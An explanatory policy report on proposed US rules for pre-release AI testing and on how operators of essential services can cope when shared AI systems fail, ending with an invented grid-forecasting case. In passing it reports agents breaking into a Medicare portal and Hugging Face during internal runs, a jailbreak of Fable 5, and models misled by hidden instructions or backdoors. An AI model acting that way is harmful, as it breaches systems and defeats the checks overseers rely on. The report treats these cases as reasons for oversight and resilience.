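The case for compulsory access is that a voluntary scheme depends on good relations between developers and the government. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court for most of 2026, and a company in that position might not want to show the government its next model. Unlike commercial testers, the NSA also knows how foreign spies attack systems. If the agency found a serious flaw before release, the developer could fix it before banks and ministries had built the model into their work.

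Twenty-one days of testing would still miss a lot. If a model fails dangerously in one of every 100,000 requests, testers would need about 300,000 varied requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). They could automate that in three weeks, provided their program recognised the failure, but random requests would almost certainly never reveal a backdoor. Fable 5 was tested before release, and a way around its safeguards was still reported within days.

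A check tied to a model's release would also not have covered the agents that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, because they were on internal runs. The FRONTIER Act does better because it would also require the largest developers' inspectors to examine the risks of using models inside the company.

A 21-day wait does more harm when it delays a repair than when it delays a new model. If officials treated a corrected version as a new model, users would keep the flawed one for three more weeks. Warner's bill would need an exception for urgent fixes, and developers would then be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent. King & Spalding also points out that the bill has no procedure for unfinished tests or for disagreements over the results.

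Giving the NSA a copy of the weights creates another place from which spies could steal them. The NSA has strong security, but it lost control of EternalBlue. It could reduce this danger by testing models on the developer's own machines, though the developer might then see what the NSA was looking for.

The most serious objection is that the NSA would have a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign governments that may use the same models it would be testing. The bill would have the NSA's director share "relevant guidance", which leaves room to withhold some findings. Foreign customers would have reason to wonder whether the NSA had reported every flaw it found in an American model.

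This objection applies more to the NSA as the inspector than to inspection itself. Congress could give the access to the Commerce Department's testing centre, which does no spying, and let the NSA suggest what to test for. The centre would need more staff and better security, and it would depend on the NSA to share what it knew.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid the conflict by keeping intelligence agencies out of the inspections. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed inspector. At least every six months, the inspector would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so neither could withhold findings from the other. AI companies have suggested an alternative, an industry body like the one that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. King & Spalding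 cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the companies.

Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. If the FRONTIER Act returns in the same form, its weakness will be that developers choose and pay their own inspectors, so a strict inspector might lose work to a lenient one, as can happen with financial auditors. The bill would therefore require inspectors to prove their independence from the AI industry. The department could also revoke an inspector's licence if models the inspector had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the inspector showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

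## How can essential work continue when a shared AI system fails?

Even careful inspectors will miss some flaws, and a supplier or government can withdraw a model that has none. Organisations that use AI for essential work therefore need a way to carry on without it, at least for a few days. Engineers already apply most of the methods to pumps, power lines and ordinary software. Every method costs money, and some create new ways to fail.

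### The case for acting early

In a Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI through power and water systems with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Those utilities are still struggling with the cyber threats that followed. The researchers expect utilities to depend even more deeply on AI because it will gradually replace workers, leaving fewer people who could step in during a failure. The three researchers also warned in January 2024 about relying on a handful of cloud companies, and they think several large cloud outages since then have proved them right.

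The year-long study gathers practices that made earlier technologies safer to adopt and applies them to AI in critical infrastructure. Its recommendations are for all branches of the US federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental organizations, though it considers many of them relevant abroad. Its main argument is that fixing problems or changing course will be very expensive once operators have built AI deeply into their equipment, whereas the current investment boom could absorb the cost of safety measures.

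This argument is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to put manual switches in a new control room, and weaker for rules about particular kinds of model, which could be out of date within a year or two.

Operators may still see resilience as a cost with no return. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that countries and firms that cope well with repeated AI accidents could end up ahead of those that developed the best models first. It supports this with four imagined scenarios, so the argument is plausible but largely untested. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, also calls for making resilience a central aim of American AI security policy. OT is operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

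Official advice on AI in such equipment already exists. Nine agencies from seven countries, including Britain and Germany, helped write CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). *Joint Guidance*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, summarises parts of it. The agencies encourage operators to test their models continuously, set up ways to oversee them and include AI in their plans for responding to incidents, but don't require them to do so.

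### An inventory of dependencies

An inventory made beforehand would have saved the American health department its hurried search for dependencies on Claude. For each AI tool, it should record:

- the model and version, and who hosts it;
- the cloud region, data sources and connecting software it relies on;
- what the tool can read and change;
- which work would stop without it, and who may switch it off.

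In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) wants operators to be able to monitor their industrial systems before they add AI to them. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, but his point holds whichever product an operator buys. Engineers with no record of a pump's normal behavior will struggle to tell whether an AI tool has changed it.

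An operator can list its own tools in a few weeks, but it needs its vendors' help to complete the inventory, and a vendor may change models without telling anyone. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) calls for governments to require transparency about cloud services, which would help with part of this problem. The main expense is the staff time needed to keep the inventory current. The operator also has to protect it, since an attacker could use it to choose targets.

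### Limits on what an AI system can do

Limits on an AI's output protect an organisation when the AI is wrong or someone has misled it. Suppose a water company uses AI to recommend how much chlorine to add. A separate controller with no AI in it blocks any dose outside a range that engineers have set, whether the dose came from a hidden instruction, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake, so the engineers don't have to predict the cause.

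CISA and its partners warn that AI could bypass safety processes, which is a good reason to keep such a controller out of the AI's reach. They also warn of drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the equipment it describes. At the water company, an ageing sensor might make the recommended dose a little worse each month without pushing it outside the permitted range. The controller wouldn't catch that, but regular laboratory tests of the water would.

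Tight limits make a tool less useful, and requiring approval for every action can wear people out. Someone who has to approve 200 actions in an eight-hour shift gets one every 2.4 minutes on average, and will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. It makes more sense to require human approval only for the few actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

### When does a second supplier help?

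A second model from another company is most useful during an outage. Suppose each of two AI services is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for less than an hour a year. If instead a fifth of each service's downtime came from failures in a cloud region they both rent, they would be down together for about 18 hours a year. A customer with both services would still be without AI for about 70 fewer hours a year than a customer with only one.

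A second supplier also helps if the first ends its contract or has to withdraw a model. It helps less if both companies answer to the same government, which is one reason some countries want their own models.

Using models from different companies is a much weaker safeguard against wrong answers, because they often make the same mistakes. If two models disagree, staff know something is wrong but still need another way to find out which one to believe.

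Adding a supplier can also make an organisation less safe. The new model needs a connection, access keys and often a copy of the organisation's data. An attacker may exploit the connection or steal the keys or data. Software that lets a customer switch between models can itself become a shared weakness, as the attacks on LiteLLM showed. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" Jackson uses, argued in the 1980s that safety devices can contribute to accidents by making a system more complicated.

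How the organisation connects the two models decides which failures it avoids.

| Arrangement | If one service stops | If an attacker misleads one model | Access to confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model can act alone | Work continues | The attack succeeds | Both suppliers have it all the time |
| Both models must agree | Work stops | The other model may block the attack | Both suppliers have it all the time |
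| The second model stays disconnected until needed | Work resumes after a switch | The attack succeeds until staff notice and switch | The second supplier gets it only in an emergency |

The first arrangement suits work that must not stop and can do little harm, such as translating public weather warnings. Requiring both models to agree is better for an action such as paying a large invoice, where a delay does less damage than a mistake. But it isn't a strong defence by itself, because an attack that works on one model may also work on the other.

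For work involving secrets, it is usually best to keep the backup model disconnected, provided that staff practise switching to it. Staff also have to test the backup on real tasks whenever either model changes, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another. For some jobs, an older method without AI is a better backup. It may be less accurate, but it is less likely to share a hidden fault with the main system.

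### Staged updates and the outages of November 2026

An organisation can stage its own updates, giving each one to a few users first, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection files. For an AI model, it can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs for several days and compare their answers. It can keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back, which engineers call a rollback. A customer whose model runs on the developer's machines also needs a contract that requires the developer to keep the old version available.

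A series of US outages in November 2026 shows why organisations may want to test even urgent fixes. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them. Microsoft's email and other services failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for four and a half hours, the longest halt to US air travel since the attacks of 11 September 2001. A software problem at JPMorgan Chase disrupted banking on Monday. On Tuesday, an internal update at Apple interrupted iCloud and Apple Pay, and the NSA said its network had suffered a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance.

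The Washington Sun then reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused the outages. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people, who said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a congressional official as saying that organisations were installing "more than the system was designed for". Reuters could not verify the report.

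Officials were more cautious in public. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, telling Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Both accounts can be true, since the rush to install fixes might lead several organisations to make different mistakes in the same week.

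The evidence that AI-found flaws led to the outages is strongest for the NSA, because Clayton publicly linked that outage to fixes for October's flaw in PHP. But The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a report by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still unknown whether AI had found the flaw.

On television, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to make the same connection for JPMorgan's outage. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) quotes him comparing the repairs to a vaccine that leaves a sore arm but improves immunity. The bank itself blamed software bugs. Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026) reports that the bank's regulator planned a closer review.

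The evidence linking the other cases to rapid patching of AI-found flaws is weaker. The FAA traced the halt in flights to newly installed routers that flooded its network. Microsoft blamed a months-old fault combined with other factors. Apple didn't publicly say whether its update was a security fix. Unnamed sources told Nextgov that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching, but the public evidence doesn't establish that AI-found flaws caused them all.

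The growing number of fixes is much better documented. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. If each fix had a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installed 170 fixes would have a 16% chance of at least one outage (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰), and one that installed 1,400 would have a 75% chance. The failure rate is invented, and no organisation uses every Microsoft product, but the calculation shows how outages could become common without anyone getting more careless.

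Many organisations seem to have less time for each fix. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that tests computer systems by attacking them, told Head Topics that organisations often install emergency fixes in core systems within hours, without full testing. These fixes also tend to change parts of the system that everything else depends on.

An organisation could reduce this danger by immediately installing fixes for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and testing other fixes properly first. Head Topics cites Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. The organisation would sometimes guess wrong, because nobody knows which flaw attackers will use next and AI helps them act faster. Earlier in the year, according to the Miami Herald, American officials considered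 cutting agencies' deadline for dealing with actively exploited flaws from two weeks to three days. Three days is still long enough to try a fix on a few machines first.

As a cheaper measure, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested that companies warn customers before taking systems offline for large updates. A hospital that knew its AI service might fail on Tuesday night could put extra staff on that shift.

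No AI model is known to have failed in these outages. But fixing a model can also have side effects, so a hospital or ministry has just as much reason to test an urgent new version before everyone uses it.

### Practising without AI

On 22 November, a problem with Delta Air Lines' automated weight and balance calculations delayed flights at Atlanta. These calculations show whether a loaded aircraft can fly safely. Phillips reports that Delta used "manual workarounds" to keep dispatching flights safely. His report doesn't suggest that the system used AI, but an airline that lost an AI tool would need the same kind of backup.

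Liz Fong-Jones, a specialist in software reliability, told Reuters that part of a system's resilience comes from people with experience of it. Reuters found no evidence that job cuts had caused the November outages. Even so, an organisation that has replaced its experienced staff with AI can't quickly rehire and retrain them. To keep skills fresh, organisations could have staff do a small share of the work by hand every week, though this would be slower.

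An unannounced exercise is the best test of whether essential work can continue without the AI system. If staff know the date, they can print the files they need or ask the one person who remembers the old procedure to come in. Around 2010, Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off some of its own servers and make sure its service could survive a failure.

A hospital or power company has to be more careful when it practices working without AI. It could remove an AI tool from one team on a quiet day while a second team keeps using it and watches for danger. A supervisor should be able to stop the exercise immediately. The work will take longer that day, and someone may make a real mistake, but staff would be more likely to make the same mistake in an emergency, when nobody would be watching for it.

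Small operators will find these precautions hardest to take. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) describes the people defending critical infrastructure as often "cyber-poor". A rural water company may have nobody to write an inventory or run an exercise, so governments that want these precautions will probably have to help pay for them.

### A grid operator loses trust in its forecasts for 72 hours

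Utilities use AI to balance supply and demand and to spot unusual behaviour on the grid, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. The following case is invented.

A regional grid operator has to schedule power stations a day ahead because some take many hours to start. It forecasts demand with an AI tool that is usually accurate to within 2%. When demand peaks at 10,000 megawatts (MW), a 2% error is 200 MW, so the operator keeps that much generation in reserve.

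An older method forecasts demand by finding a past day with similar weather and adjusting that day's figures. Its forecasts are usually within 5%, or 500 MW, of actual demand. The operator still runs it every morning, and an alarm sounds if its forecast differs from the AI system's by more than 700 MW, because the usual errors of the two methods can't add up to a larger gap.

At 6 a.m. on a Monday in January, the alarm sounds. The AI tool predicts an evening peak of 9,100 MW, but the older, cruder method predicts 10,000 MW. A second company's AI tool predicts 9,150 MW. The shift supervisor checks the inventory and finds that both AI tools get their weather data through the same connector. She decides that their agreement proves little and disconnects both tools from the scheduling software.

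The operator has already scheduled 9,300 MW for the evening, which covers the AI forecast and its usual reserve. Under the older method, it needs 10,000 MW plus a reserve of 500 MW, which is 1,200 MW more than it has scheduled. It starts 600 MW of fast gas turbines and pays factories to use 200 MW less. It asks a neighbouring grid for the remaining 400 MW, but the neighbour uses the same forecasting tool and has just discovered that it is short too. The operator gets through the evening with only 100 MW more than its forecast. If demand had been more than 1% higher than expected, it would have had to cut some customers off.

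On Tuesday an engineer compares the tool's temperatures with those on the national weather service's website. The connector has been resending the previous day's weather forecast whenever a new one arrives late. Nobody noticed while the weather was settled, but now a cold front has arrived. The connector's maker fixes it by Wednesday morning. For another 24 hours, the operator checks the tool's new forecasts against actual demand without using them for scheduling, then reconnects the tool at 6 a.m. on Thursday.

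| What the operator had to do | What it had prepared | What could have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | An older forecast and an alarm | Staff discover the shortage as demand rises that evening |
| Stop using the tool | Written authority for the supervisor and a tested way to disconnect it | The tool keeps affecting schedules while managers discuss it |
| Judge the second tool | An inventory of data sources | Staff trust two forecasts with the same error |
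| Find more power | Fast turbines and contracts with factories | Power cuts on Monday evening |
| Forecast by hand for three days | Nine trained people, three for each eight-hour shift | Tired staff make mistakes |
| Return to normal | An agreed test and records of actual demand | Staff reconnect a tool that still has the fault |

The operator also keeps an extra 300 MW in reserve for the whole 72 hours because the older method is less accurate. If each megawatt costs $20 an hour, this reserve costs $432,000 (300 × 72 × 20). Three weeks at the same price would cost about $3 million. Nine people also could not keep up the work for long without relief. The operator could reduce its risk on the first evening at little expense by asking its neighbours in advance which forecasting tools they use. If they all use the same one, it should arrange emergency power from elsewhere.
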